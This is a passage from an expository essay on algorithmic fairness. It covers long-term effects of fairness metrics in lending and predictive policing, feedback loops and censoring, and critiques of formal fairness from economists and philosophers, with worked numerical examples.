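The most direct solution is to ask people which groups they belong to. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) recommends that the IRS collect race data and argues that the lack of it had kept the agency from finding and correcting the racial disparity in audits.

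European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, who may process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI.

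This removes a legal obstacle but does not oblige anyone to answer the question. Buyl and De Bie note that disadvantaged groups may distrust such requests because of past discrimination, and that revealing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can lead to distress, social exclusion or violence. A company that collects the data to protect these people also creates a list of them, which an employee could leak or a later government could demand.

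Inferring people's group membership instead of asking for it raises the same privacy problem, because a company can also compile a list of a group's members from guesses, and the list will include some people by mistake. Inference is also of limited use beyond race and ethnicity, because a surname and address are weak evidence of a person's disability or sexual orientation.

The tax study suggests a partial compromise. Treasury economists matched taxpayers to voter records in a separate, restricted environment and gave the rest of the team only anonymized results. The IRS could learn that it had a problem without knowing every taxpayer's race. A company could ask a trusted outside body to survey a sample of its applicants and report only the gaps between groups. This works better for large groups than for small ones. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about five members of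 a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, too few to measure a gap reliably. Even a summary of their results could reveal who they are.

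## How decisions change the population they are made about

An analyst who knew every applicant's group and outcome could calculate any of the standard fairness metrics exactly, but only for a single moment. A loan changes what the borrower owes and can afford, a patrol changes police records, and a rejection may persuade someone not to apply again. Each round of decisions therefore leaves a somewhat different population for the next round.

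### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask whether fairness metrics help the groups they are meant to protect once decisions have had their effects. In their credit example, each person has a probability ρ of repaying a loan. A borrower who repays gains 75 points on a credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. The expected change from receiving a loan is

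75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. Below that, a loan does the borrower more harm on average than a rejection, which the model assumes leaves the score unchanged.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only from lending to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that only maximizes profit will therefore reject people with a 67% to 80% chance, who would have benefited on average, but it will make no loans that lower the borrower's expected score. A fairness constraint can help a group if it extends lending into that range, but can harm the group if it extends lending below 67%.

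Suppose group A has 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 40 have a 70% chance, and 40 have a 10% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of group A that gets a loan | Average change in group A's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (the most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 60% | +13.5 |
| 71% | 0 |
| 90% | −24.8 |

The effect of demographic parity on group A depends on how many people in group B are likely to repay. Suppose group B has 1,000 people, of whom 900 have a 90% chance of repaying and 100 have a 70% chance. Raising the common lending rate by one percentage point adds ten borrowers from group B and only one from group A, so the bank accepts its losses on group A and lends to 90% of both groups. Group A's average score falls by about 25 points. If only 600 people in group B had a 90% chance of repaying, the common rate would be 60% and group A's average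 score would rise. With 710, it would hardly change.

Equal opportunity gives a milder result. Lending to the 900 reaches 92% of the people in group B who would repay. In group A, the 60 stronger applicants include 46 of the 50 expected repayers, also 92%, so the bank lends to about 60 people and the group's average rises by 13 points. But this depends on few of the weakest applicants being likely to repay. If their chance of repaying were 40% instead of 10%, the bank would also have to lend to about 28 of them, and the group's average would fall by 3 points.

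Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, A. Suppose profit-maximizing loans reach 27 of group A's 30 expected repayers, but only 75% of those in the much larger group B. The most profitable way to equalize the two rates may be to cut group A's loans from 30 to 25. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity never reduces lending to group A when the bank would otherwise lend to a smaller share of group A than of group B. They also found that each metric does better than the other in some cases, so the two can't be ranked in general.

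They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one ratio of losses to profits, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity affected them about as much as profit maximization did. With a ratio of ten to one, the bank was more cautious and none of the policies lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points and the bank's costs were assumed. The exercise shows that parity could do harm in a realistic population, but nobody observed a bank causing that harm.

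The case for fairness constraints is stronger when the bank underestimates how often a group repays, because it then lends the group too little without them. Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct approach, in which the bank maximizes the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the first example, the bank would also lend to the 40 people with a 70% chance of repaying, and each of those loans would lose, on average, half of what a repaid loan earns. This approach requires no comparison with group B, but the bank must know how a loan affects a borrower.

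### Records that follow the patrol

Police forces use predictive policing software to forecast crime and decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 55 records from the first and 45 from the second. Each day the software sends them to the district with more records, and they record one crime there. After 100 days the first district has 155 of the 200 records, or 78%. After 1,000 days it has 96%. Anyone who compares the forecasts with the records will find no errors, because the police find a crime every day where the software sends them.

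Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that a real program could behave like this. According to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), Lum and Isaac gave past drug crime records from Oakland, California, to PredPol, a program used by Los Angeles and other cities. They compared its predictions with estimates from public health data of where drug users lived. When newly discovered crimes fed back into the program, it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods and its predictions moved away from the estimated crime rates. These neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

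Patrols can still be misallocated when the police choose a district at random, with odds in proportion to its records, instead of always choosing the district with more records. Ensign and colleagues model this gentler rule as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Drawing a ball decides where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When crime rates are equal, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck in the early days. If the districts start with 55 and 45 records, the first district's share will probably end up between 45% and 65%, and further patrolling will not bring it to the correct 50%. When crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, nearly all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate.

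Including crimes that residents report makes the software's patrol assignments less skewed, because residents can call the police wherever patrols are, but some skew remains. Suppose one of two districts has twice as much crime as the other, and the software gives equal weight to accurate resident reports and to crimes that patrols discover. Patrols should go to the district with more crime 67% of the time, but the software eventually sends them there 73% of the time.

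Ensign and colleagues propose that the software discard some of the crimes police discover. If police go to one district 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other district. In the example with 55 and 45 records, a patrol assigned at random would go to the first district 55% of the time, and the software would keep 45% of its discoveries there. The figures are reversed for the second district, so each district would add about 25 records over 100 days and the shares would drift towards 50%. The software could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from districts police visit more often, much as analysts reweight loan records to make up for rejected applicants.

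"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests a correction that filters the data going into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the code. The test covered two Oakland areas with 609 and 379 past records, where estimated rates of drug use implied that 57% of patrols should go to the first. Without the correction, an urn model sent every patrol there. With it, both the urn model and PredPol settled near 57%, though PredPol's predictions fluctuated a good deal.

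But the correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, which rules out always visiting the one with more records, and if the force can tell discovered crimes from reported ones. Most importantly, Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in every district. If officers make arrests in one district for conduct they ignore in another, the corrected software will learn the arrest rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may then fail. They also assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which someone worried about the burdens of policing might dispute.

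### When people stop applying

Suppose 100 people in a group would repay a loan and the bank approves 60 of them. The other 40 stop applying. If the same 60 apply the next year and the bank approves them all again, its true positive rate for the group rises from 60% to 100%, although it has not treated anybody better. The residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou studied came from past decisions, but here the rule being tested drives away the people whose rejections would have lowered its measured rate.

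In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated a version of this with 1,000 applicants over five rounds. Each applicant could see what happened to ten others, eight from their own group. Applicants left if the bank turned them down twice when they could have repaid, or if it turned them down and, among the applicants they knew, rejected their group more often than the other. Applicants whom the bank correctly rejected also left. The last row of the table shows long-term counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's later chance of approval be the same as if they had belonged to the other group. Long-term unfairness measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the effects of decisions accumulate, and zero is best.

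| Constraint on the bank | Still applying in round 5 | Gap between groups in share still applying, round 2 | The same gap, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 27 points | 14 points | 0.24 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 9 points | 3 points | 0.61 |
| Equal opportunity | 22% | 4 points | 4 points | 0.33 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24% | 1 point | 2 points | 0.05 |

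Without a fairness constraint, the disadvantaged group went from being about two-thirds as likely as the other group to still be applying in round 2 to about a third as likely in round 5, assuming the groups started at the same size. The share still applying fell from about 57% to 8% in the disadvantaged group and from 84% to 22% in the other, so the difference between the groups appears to halve even though the relative disparity grew. The unconstrained bank also scored better on long-term unfairness when people could leave than when they had to stay. Dankloff and colleagues attribute this to survivorship bias, because the people the bank served worst were no longer counted. Demographic parity and equal opportunity kept more people applying but ended with more long-term unfairness than no constraint.

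These results depend heavily on invented rules about when applicants give up. Real applicants may persist longer or go to another lender, and someone whom a competitor serves well has lost less than someone who leaves the credit market.

People can also keep applying without their outcomes ever entering the data. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses "censoring" for cases where a regularly retrained model keeps rejecting every member of some group. The model's owner never sees an outcome for them, so retraining cannot correct the mistake. Censoring can begin with unrepresentative data, poorer data about one group, a temporary tightening of the approval standard, or a change in the population. Suppose 70 of 100 people in a group repay, but the lender wrongly records 40% of those repayments as defaults. Its files then show 42 repayments and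 58 defaults, and a model that predicts the more common outcome rejects the whole group from then on.

The usual accuracy tests do not reveal this. In one simulation, Chien and colleagues trained a model on data that left out everyone in one group who had the good outcome. The group made up 15% of the population, and the model never approved any of them. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random person with the good outcome above a random person without it. On the data the system had collected, this model scored 81% and a model that started with representative data scored 80%, so an owner comparing the two on those records would have chosen the first. In the full population, the first model scored 66% and the second scored 76%.

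Censoring is sometimes right, since some of the people a bank never approves would have defaulted, but the bank cannot find out which ones. Chien and colleagues consider two safeguards: approving some people at random, and recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be approved. Recourse works best when the change makes applicants more likely to repay. Otherwise, they may learn to look creditworthy without becoming so. Random approval avoids this problem but leads to the extra defaults described earlier.

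### One round and many rounds

The verdict on a fairness metric can change again over further rounds of decisions. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which a Google team led by Alexander D'Amour extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. The equal opportunity constraint led the bank to make significantly more loans to the group with lower credit scores than it did when maximizing profit, but that group's average score also fell further behind. Whether the constraint helped depends on whether a loan is good in itself or only as a way to a better credit record.

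The team also found that equal opportunity in every round does not guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose the bank approves 50% of creditworthy people in each group in the first year and 90% in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants in year 1, approved | 100, of whom 50 | 300, of whom 150 |
| Creditworthy applicants in year 2, approved | 300, of whom 270 | 100, of whom 90 |
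| Approval rate over both years | 80% | 60% |

This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with years in place of Berkeley's departments. If the bank's decisions in the first year affect who applies in the second, they may have helped cause the difference in timing.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending in which past decisions affect both people's wealth and their urge to apply. The simulated men start out wealthier than the women, as in the income data used. A lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity soon had almost no gap in approval rates. Yet the share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 9–12%. Men eventually filed four times as many applications as women. When the researchers instead penalized the lender for the difference in average wealth between men and women,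 that difference shrank from about 1,087 to 47, and the lender still earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

A policy designed for long-run fairness can be unfair in the meantime. In simulations in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023), a lending policy eventually brought two groups close together, but their chances of getting a loan differed widely for the first 20 steps. Someone rejected in that period gains little from equality later. A fair state also may not last. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), groups that have reached parity drift apart again by chance, and a very small advantage from social connections can keep them apart.

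### Learning over time from incomplete outcomes

Most of this work assumes that the decision-maker eventually sees every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo drop that assumption in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. A bank that checks equal opportunity only among people it accepted will always find a gap of zero, because everyone in that set was accepted. The researchers therefore train a second model to predict the missing outcomes of rejected people.

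Errors in the predictions also affect the estimated gap between groups. Suppose the bank rejects half of group A and a fifth of group B, and the model overstates the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected people in both. The estimated share who would repay is then 5 points too high in group A and 2 points too high in group B, so the estimated gap is wrong by 3 points. In general, the error for a group is its rejection rate times the model's average error on the people rejected. To guarantee that the true gap is at most 5 points, the bank can keep both the estimated gap and the largest possible error in that estimate below 2.5 points.

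The training method estimates the model's error on rejected people by reweighting the people accepted in earlier rounds, which works poorly if the two groups have little in common. It therefore penalizes the policy both for large estimated gaps and for separating accepted from rejected people too sharply. The second penalty pushes the policy to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain.

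They tested the method in three simulations based on American credit scores, the COMPAS data and a Brazilian school exam. Each decision-maker started with a balance of 1,000, and the target was a gap of at most 0.05. The table compares the new method with one that only maximizes the balance.

| Simulation and what should be equal | Gap, balance only | Gap, new method | Average balance, balance only | Average balance, new method |
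|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: approval of people who would repay | 0.38 | 0.03 | 1,625 | 1,246 |
| Bail: accuracy of decisions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 999 | 991 |
| School programme: share who pass the exam | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1,220 | 1,132 |

In the lending test, three existing methods for limiting disparities left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 because they used data only on accepted applicants. The new method did as well as one with access to every outcome, but it cost the bank about 60% of its gain over the starting balance. In the school test, no method reached the target, partly because one decision changes a student's chances only a little.

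Like the reweighting of loan records, the method relies on overlap and on decisions that depend only on recorded features. It also assumes that people respond to decisions in the same way throughout. A variant that broke the overlap assumption, by always rejecting the applicants with the lowest chances of approval, still kept the lending gap at 0.05. The simulations are simple. In the bail test, for example, the only change is that a released person who reoffends gains another prior offence.

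### Whether anyone can check the dynamics

A sceptic can object that long-run results depend on guesses about how people will react, while a snapshot at least describes decisions that happened. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating lending, opioid risk scores and policing, takes its assumptions from earlier studies, but its developers call the results "what-if" analysis and compare them with other analyses instead of with real events. Creager and co-authors (2019) observe that papers in this field tend to propose their own model of one domain, find unfairness in the model, and offer a policy that reduces it. They recommend drawing the assumptions as causal graphs, which would make the models easier to compare, though the assumptions could still be wrong.

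Small changes in the guessed values can reverse a result. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, a loan would help only borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying, which is also the bank's break-even point. In the first lending example, equal opportunity would then lower group A's average score by about 8 points instead of raising it by 13. The Eutopia simulation instead assumes that defaulting leaves a borrower no poorer. Lending to nearly everyone therefore cannot hurt the borrowers, so the simulation's case for equalizing wealth is weaker than it appears from the numbers. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, 2020) reached a similar conclusion in theory, finding that the same constraints can promote equality or worsen disparity, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications.

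The objection is a good reason not to choose a lending policy based on its performance in a simulation, but it is a weaker defense of judging fairness from data at a single point in time. Anyone who uses such data to claim that a rule protects a group over time also makes an assumption about how the population changes, usually that decisions don't affect it in ways that matter. To show that a metric can fail, a critic needs only one plausible model, which need not be the correct one. The evidence on policing is the least vulnerable to the objection, because the feedback requires little more than patrols finding crime where they go and software learning from what they find.

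Some of the guesses can also be checked by measurement. A lender can track borrowers' credit scores after they repay or default, and count how many people from each group apply each year. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair delayed effects below a limit the user sets. This gives some protection against drawing conclusions from too little data, but conditions can still change afterwards. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that economic trends can alter who applies for loans, so a lender has to keep checking. The hardest thing to measure is what would have happened under a different rule. A bank could learn something about this by introducing a new rule in some branches before others and tracking everyone who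 applied, including the people it turned away.

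## Inequality that lies outside the decision

A bank could track every applicant for decades, find that its lending satisfied its chosen fairness metric in every round, and still operate in a deeply unjust city. People in one group might be less likely to be creditworthy because they went to worse schools and earn less, and a rejection might harm them more. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued that a decision rule can satisfy a metric while injustice remains before the decision, after it, or in the relationship between the people involved.

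### Merit on the employer's terms

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make three objections to the leading fairness metrics. The metrics let a decision-maker justify inequality by differences in "merit", meaning whatever serves the decision-maker's goal. They cover how the algorithm treats people but not its effect on inequality in the wider population. Because they compare groups, they also do not measure inequality among members of the same group.

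In their model, an employer hires (W = 1) or rejects (W = 0) each applicant. Write M for the applicant's merit, such as productivity, and c for the cost of hiring. The employer chooses the rule that maximizes the average of

W × (M − c).

The applicant cares about something else, Y, such as income. Kasy and Abebe's main fairness metric is predictive parity, which here requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit.

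Suppose groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, and 60 in group A and 80 in group B would be productive. A productive worker brings in 1, an unproductive worker brings in nothing, and hiring either one costs 0.5. A firm that knows only each applicant's group expects to gain from hiring each of them, so it hires them all. The firm then buys an algorithm that predicts productivity perfectly.

| | Firm knows only the group | Firm predicts perfectly |
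|---|---|---|
| Hired from group A | 100 | 60 |
| Hired from group B | 100 | 80 |
| Productive share of those hired, A and B | 60% and 80% | 100% and 100% |
| People without a job | 0 | 60 |
| Firm's profit | 40 | 70 |

The firm used to fail predictive parity and now satisfies it, along with equalized odds. But 60 people have lost their jobs, two-thirds of them from group A. If having a job counts as 1 and having none as 0, the variance of outcomes has risen from 0 to 0.21. The example assumes that people the firm rejects get nothing and that its extra profit never reaches them. In a country with generous unemployment benefits, the more accurate rule might do much less harm.

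A second case concerns the wider population. Half of each group is productive. Everyone in group A starts with no wealth, everyone in group B starts with one unit, and a job adds one unit. A subsidy for hiring from group A leads the firm to hire all 100 people in that group but only the productive half of group B, so the firm fails predictive parity. Abolishing the subsidy restores predictive parity, but it also doubles the gap in average wealth between the groups, from 0.5 to 1, and leaves 50 people in group A with nothing.

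Requiring predictive parity can also do damage. Suppose each hire costs the firm 0.7. Group A has 25 applicants at each merit level from 0 to 3, and group B has 50 at level 1 and 50 at level 2. The firm hires everyone above level 0, so its recruits from group A average 2 and those from group B average 1.5. If a regulator demands predictive parity, the firm's cheapest response is to reject the 50 weaker applicants in group B, which benefits nobody in group A. Hiring the 25 applicants at level 0 would also equalize the averages, but it would cost the firm slightly more.

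Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS data to estimate how long defendants would spend in jail under different scores. In one scenario they lowered each Black defendant's score by a point and raised each white defendant's by a point. In another, the score predicted reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reoffending among those scored above 4, Black and white | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
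| Average days in jail, Black and white | 49 and 37 | 53 and 29 | 66 and 43 |
| Range covering the middle half of defendants, in days | 24 | 25 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves from left to right. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within racial groups grows at each step, but their figures support this only in part. The racial gap in jail time grows from 12 to 24 days at the first step and then stays about the same. Perfect prediction mainly widens the differences between individuals. The estimates also assume that defendants with the same recorded features received higher or lower scores as if by chance, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

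### What an algorithm changes, and who sets its goal

Kasy and Abebe would ask an algorithm's owner two other questions. One is how much the algorithm changes inequality, both between and within groups. To answer this, an auditor must choose an outcome such as income, a measure of inequality, and a population, often much larger than the set of people the algorithm decides about. The auditor then estimates how a favourable decision affects different kinds of people and works out what would happen under another rule. These estimates require past decisions that were partly random, or at least depended only on recorded features.

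The other question is who chooses the algorithm's goal. Kasy and Abebe suggest inferring from a decision rule how much weight it implicitly gives each person's welfare. Suppose a place in a training programme costs an agency $1,000 and would raise one applicant's income by $2,000 and another's by $5,000. If the agency admits only the first, it acts as though it values each extra dollar of income at 50 cents or more for the first applicant and at 20 cents or less for the second. This calculation shows whose interests the rule favours. To explain why it favours them, one has to look into who owns the data and who wrote the objective.

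Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests. In one of his examples, a company declines to promote two Black employees because an algorithm predicts that they will have more caring duties and so less time to work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profit as intended.

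He supports the charge with a proof that the metrics come close to holding when an employer's decisions come close to those of an employer who could observe merit directly. If the wage is half of what a productive worker brings in, the gap between two groups' true positive rates is at most

e × (1/a + 1/b),

where e is the share of applicants the employer gets wrong, and a and b are the shares of all applicants who are productive members of groups A and B. In the first hiring example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, so an employer who is wrong about 1% of applicants can have a gap of at most 6 percentage points.

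The guarantee weakens quickly as errors increase. By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS misclassified about a third of defendants, and at that error rate the formula allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points, so it sets no limit. A profit-maximizing lender or employer with imperfect predictions can therefore fail these metrics badly, and a law requiring it to meet them would constrain it. Kasy's criticism also does not apply to demographic parity, which ignores merit. But he points out that equal hiring rates do not produce equal welfare if one group starts out poorer.

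### A perfect score in an unequal county

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a similar argument from law and political philosophy. He uses "formal algorithmic fairness" to mean judging a decision in isolation by whether it treats like cases alike. The best possible outcome under this approach would be a score that made no mistakes. With such a score, the example court, where the base rates were 0.5 and 0.3, would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would still detain half of group A (300 of 600 people) and 30% of group B (300 of 1,000).

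Green attributes the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants to past and present discrimination, in addition to any bias in whom the police arrest. Using a perfectly accurate score would therefore look fair but would punish people for conditions that others had imposed on them.

His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts from the social hierarchy around a decision. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, he recommends first reducing the disparities that feed into the decision and the harm that follows an unfavourable one, and only then asking whether an algorithm could help. The two approaches lead to very different policies on pretrial detention.

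| | Formal | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Judges may misjudge risk or be biased | Disadvantage raises some groups' risk, and courts respond to risk with jail |
| Reform | Give judges an accurate score, or balance several metrics | Widen access to education, welfare and housing; detain fewer people; offer support to those at high risk |
| Role for algorithms | Recommending release or detention | Directing people to support, or helping to clear old criminal records |

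Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies without any observed rise in reoffending. He also cites research finding that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. The first finding is weaker evidence, because places that choose to detain fewer people may differ from those that do not.

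The title's claim of an escape from the impossibility result is partly right. The metrics would no longer conflict if the groups' base rates became equal, but equalising them could take generations, and judges have to decide cases now. If a high score led to help instead of jail, the metrics would still conflict, but mistakes would matter far less, as in Fleisher's example of free anger management counselling. A county with 100 places on a support programme and 300 eligible defendants would still have to choose between them, and those choices would also have error rates.

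Green would still use the standard metrics in some cases. He thinks formal fairness is the right test when neither the disparity nor the decision's consequences reflect a social hierarchy, but he doubts that this is often true of high-stakes decisions.

### Injustice that a decision inherits

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has proposed a narrower principle than Green's, which is that we have a reason not to do something if it would compound an earlier injustice. An insurer that charges a woman more because her husband beats her may have priced the risk correctly, but it makes her pay for his abuse. Accuracy does not justify the premium, which is harmful because it tracks the effects of that abuse. Other reasons can outweigh Hellman's, such as the safety of the people a defendant might attack. The principle is also hard to apply using only a person's file, because a risk score does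 not show how much of the risk comes from injustice.

Inequality often has no single wrongdoer behind it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used "structural injustice" for cases in which many people, mostly acting within accepted rules, together leave a group exposed to deprivation or domination. For example, a landlord charges the market rent, an employer moves to the suburbs, and a bus company cuts an unprofitable route. As a result, a single mother loses her job and then her flat. A tenant-screening algorithm can then reject her for having no income without making an error.

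Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's idea to algorithmic fairness in 2022. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024), she argues that the field cannot currently accommodate structural injustice because its criteria reduce fairness to a single metric and leave out "power structures and social dynamics". Hertweck and her co-authors agree, and warn against treating a satisfied metric as proof of justice.

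They still defend a smaller role for group metrics, because every real system falls short of how a theory of justice says benefits should be distributed among individuals. A metric can show whether the shortfalls affect mostly one group. Suppose ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are only 40 units. If they shared it equally, all ten would die, so the best available plan feeds eight people and fails two. If systems like this one repeatedly fail people from the same group, that is an injustice that the theory of who should get food does not describe.

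Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton are more critical of how researchers use ideals. In their view, much of the field describes a feature of a just world, such as equal hiring rates, measures how far a real system is from it, and tries to close the gap. Two engineering firms might each hire women at a rate 20 percentage points below the rate for men. One has interviewers who prefer men, while the other recruits from a college that until recently discouraged women from studying engineering. Retraining the interviewers wouldn't narrow the gap at the second firm. An ideal of equal rates doesn't identify the cause of the gap, who should act, or whether forcing the rates together would help the women concerned.

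### Equal offers and unequal standing

Anderson's own theory concerns how people relate to one another more than what each of them has. It aims to end oppression and create a community of equals, a view known as relational equality. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, use a simple game to show that the standard definitions of fairness can permit very unequal relations.

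A firm offers a candidate a wage, and she accepts it or looks elsewhere. A wage of 1 just covers her needs, and the firm breaks even at 2. Both have beliefs about what other firms would pay her, and the firm believes a replacement would cost at least 1.5.

| | Both believe other firms would pay her 0.8 | Both believe other firms would pay her 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage offered and accepted | 0.8 | 1.5 |
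| Candidate's gain (wage − 1) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Firm's gain (2 − wage) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

She is equally productive in both cases. Each outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nobody expects to do better by acting differently and nothing that happens contradicts anyone's beliefs. Because she accepts the low offer, neither side finds out what other firms would have paid. Fish and Stark call an equilibrium "blatantly unfair" if one party loses or gains nothing even though both would gain in another equilibrium.

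A firm that offers 0.8 to everyone satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness. Fish and Stark prove that rules satisfying each of these definitions can be blatantly unfair in a wide class of games, and they extend the result to a causal definition. They also show that the same low offer can be harmless, because a candidate who knows that other firms pay 1.5 turns it down and takes a better job. No test of the firm's offers alone can distinguish the unfair case from the harmless one.

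Better data would solve the problem only if beliefs about what other firms would pay are wrong. These are games of "complete information", which means that the players know the rules and each other's payoffs, though they can be wrong about what others would do. If other firms would pay 1.5, publishing their wages would let the candidate turn down a lower offer. But if every firm offers her little because it believes her other options are poor, the belief is true, and complete data would only confirm it.

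Fish and Stark acknowledge that the proof is not difficult. Much of it relies on the fact that treating everyone equally badly satisfies a comparative metric. Their measure of unequal standing also concerns who gets what. A minimum wage of 1.2 would prevent the bad outcome without anyone defining a social relation. It would not give the candidate a say in how the firm treats her once she works there, which matters a great deal to Anderson but lies outside the model.

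### What history and critical theory add

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critical works published between 2015 and 2021 in fields including feminist studies, critical race studies, and science and technology studies. Many of them focus less on how to repair the metrics than on why people came to think of fairness this way.

In work on the history of insurance that Weinberg summarizes, Rodrigo Ochigame traces the modern idea of corporate risk in the United States partly to disputes before the Civil War over who should bear the loss when enslaved people revolted at sea. When civil rights and feminist activists later attacked insurers for pricing by group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical matter. The argument shifted from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether they did so accurately. Much of the COMPAS dispute similarly concerned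 which errors to equalize, not whether courts should jail people on the basis of predictions. A tainted history does not by itself show that a method is wrong, but it is a reason to ask who benefits when a political question is treated as a statistical one.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whose work is also in Weinberg's survey, argues that fairness research has inherited the weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law. It focuses on individual bad actors, treats race, sex and class one at a time, and concentrates on a few goods such as jobs and loans. It also studies how some people become disadvantaged but not how others become advantaged.

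Scholars of race object to the symmetry of group metrics. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) quotes Alex Hanna and co-authors, who argue that putting racial categories into "a mathematically comparable form" denies that they are part of a hierarchy. For example, the impact ratio is 0.8 whether an employer selects 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants or the reverse, although only the first disparity adds to a long history of exclusion. A defender can reply that symmetry is a virtue in a legal rule, because it protects everyone and does not require courts to rank groups by how much they have suffered. That argument is weaker as a guide to what researchers should study.

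Weinberg also discusses companies that use fairness work to avoid regulation, design processes that leave out the people affected, and "predatory inclusion", in which systems include marginalized groups on terms that harm them. For example, a face recognition system that becomes as accurate for Black people as for white people could make a heavily policed neighbourhood easier to watch. A programme run with Amazon funded her survey, and she observes that its call for proposals was based on the assumption that AI is beneficial.

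### When a constraint harms the people it should help

Some statisticians and economists reject the standard metrics for nearly the opposite reason, that enforcing them can hurt disadvantaged people. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening, with the same 1.5% threshold as the earlier example, to test three common requirements: leaving race out of the model, equalizing decision rates, and equalizing error rates.

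If the model left out race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, while about 9% of white patients would be screened unnecessarily. With accurate estimates and a single threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Equalizing these error rates at 0.7% would require thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, and would do the same kind of harm as equalizing screening rates.

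Corbett-Davies and colleagues generalize the argument with a theorem. The members of a college committee might disagree about how to weigh the number of future graduates against the number of students from a disadvantaged group, though all of them want more of both. An admissions policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if every member prefers some other policy with no more places. According to the theorem, for almost every possible pool of applicants, any policy that satisfies certain fairness definitions is strongly Pareto dominated.

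An efficient policy admits the strongest applicants within each group, so with two groups it can be described by two cut-offs. Because the number of places is fixed, choosing one cut-off determines the other, which leaves room for one further condition. Demographic parity imposes only one, but equalized odds imposes two, so the cut-offs can meet both and fill the available places only by coincidence. Otherwise, to satisfy equalized odds, the college has to turn away some applicants in favour of weaker ones from the same group.

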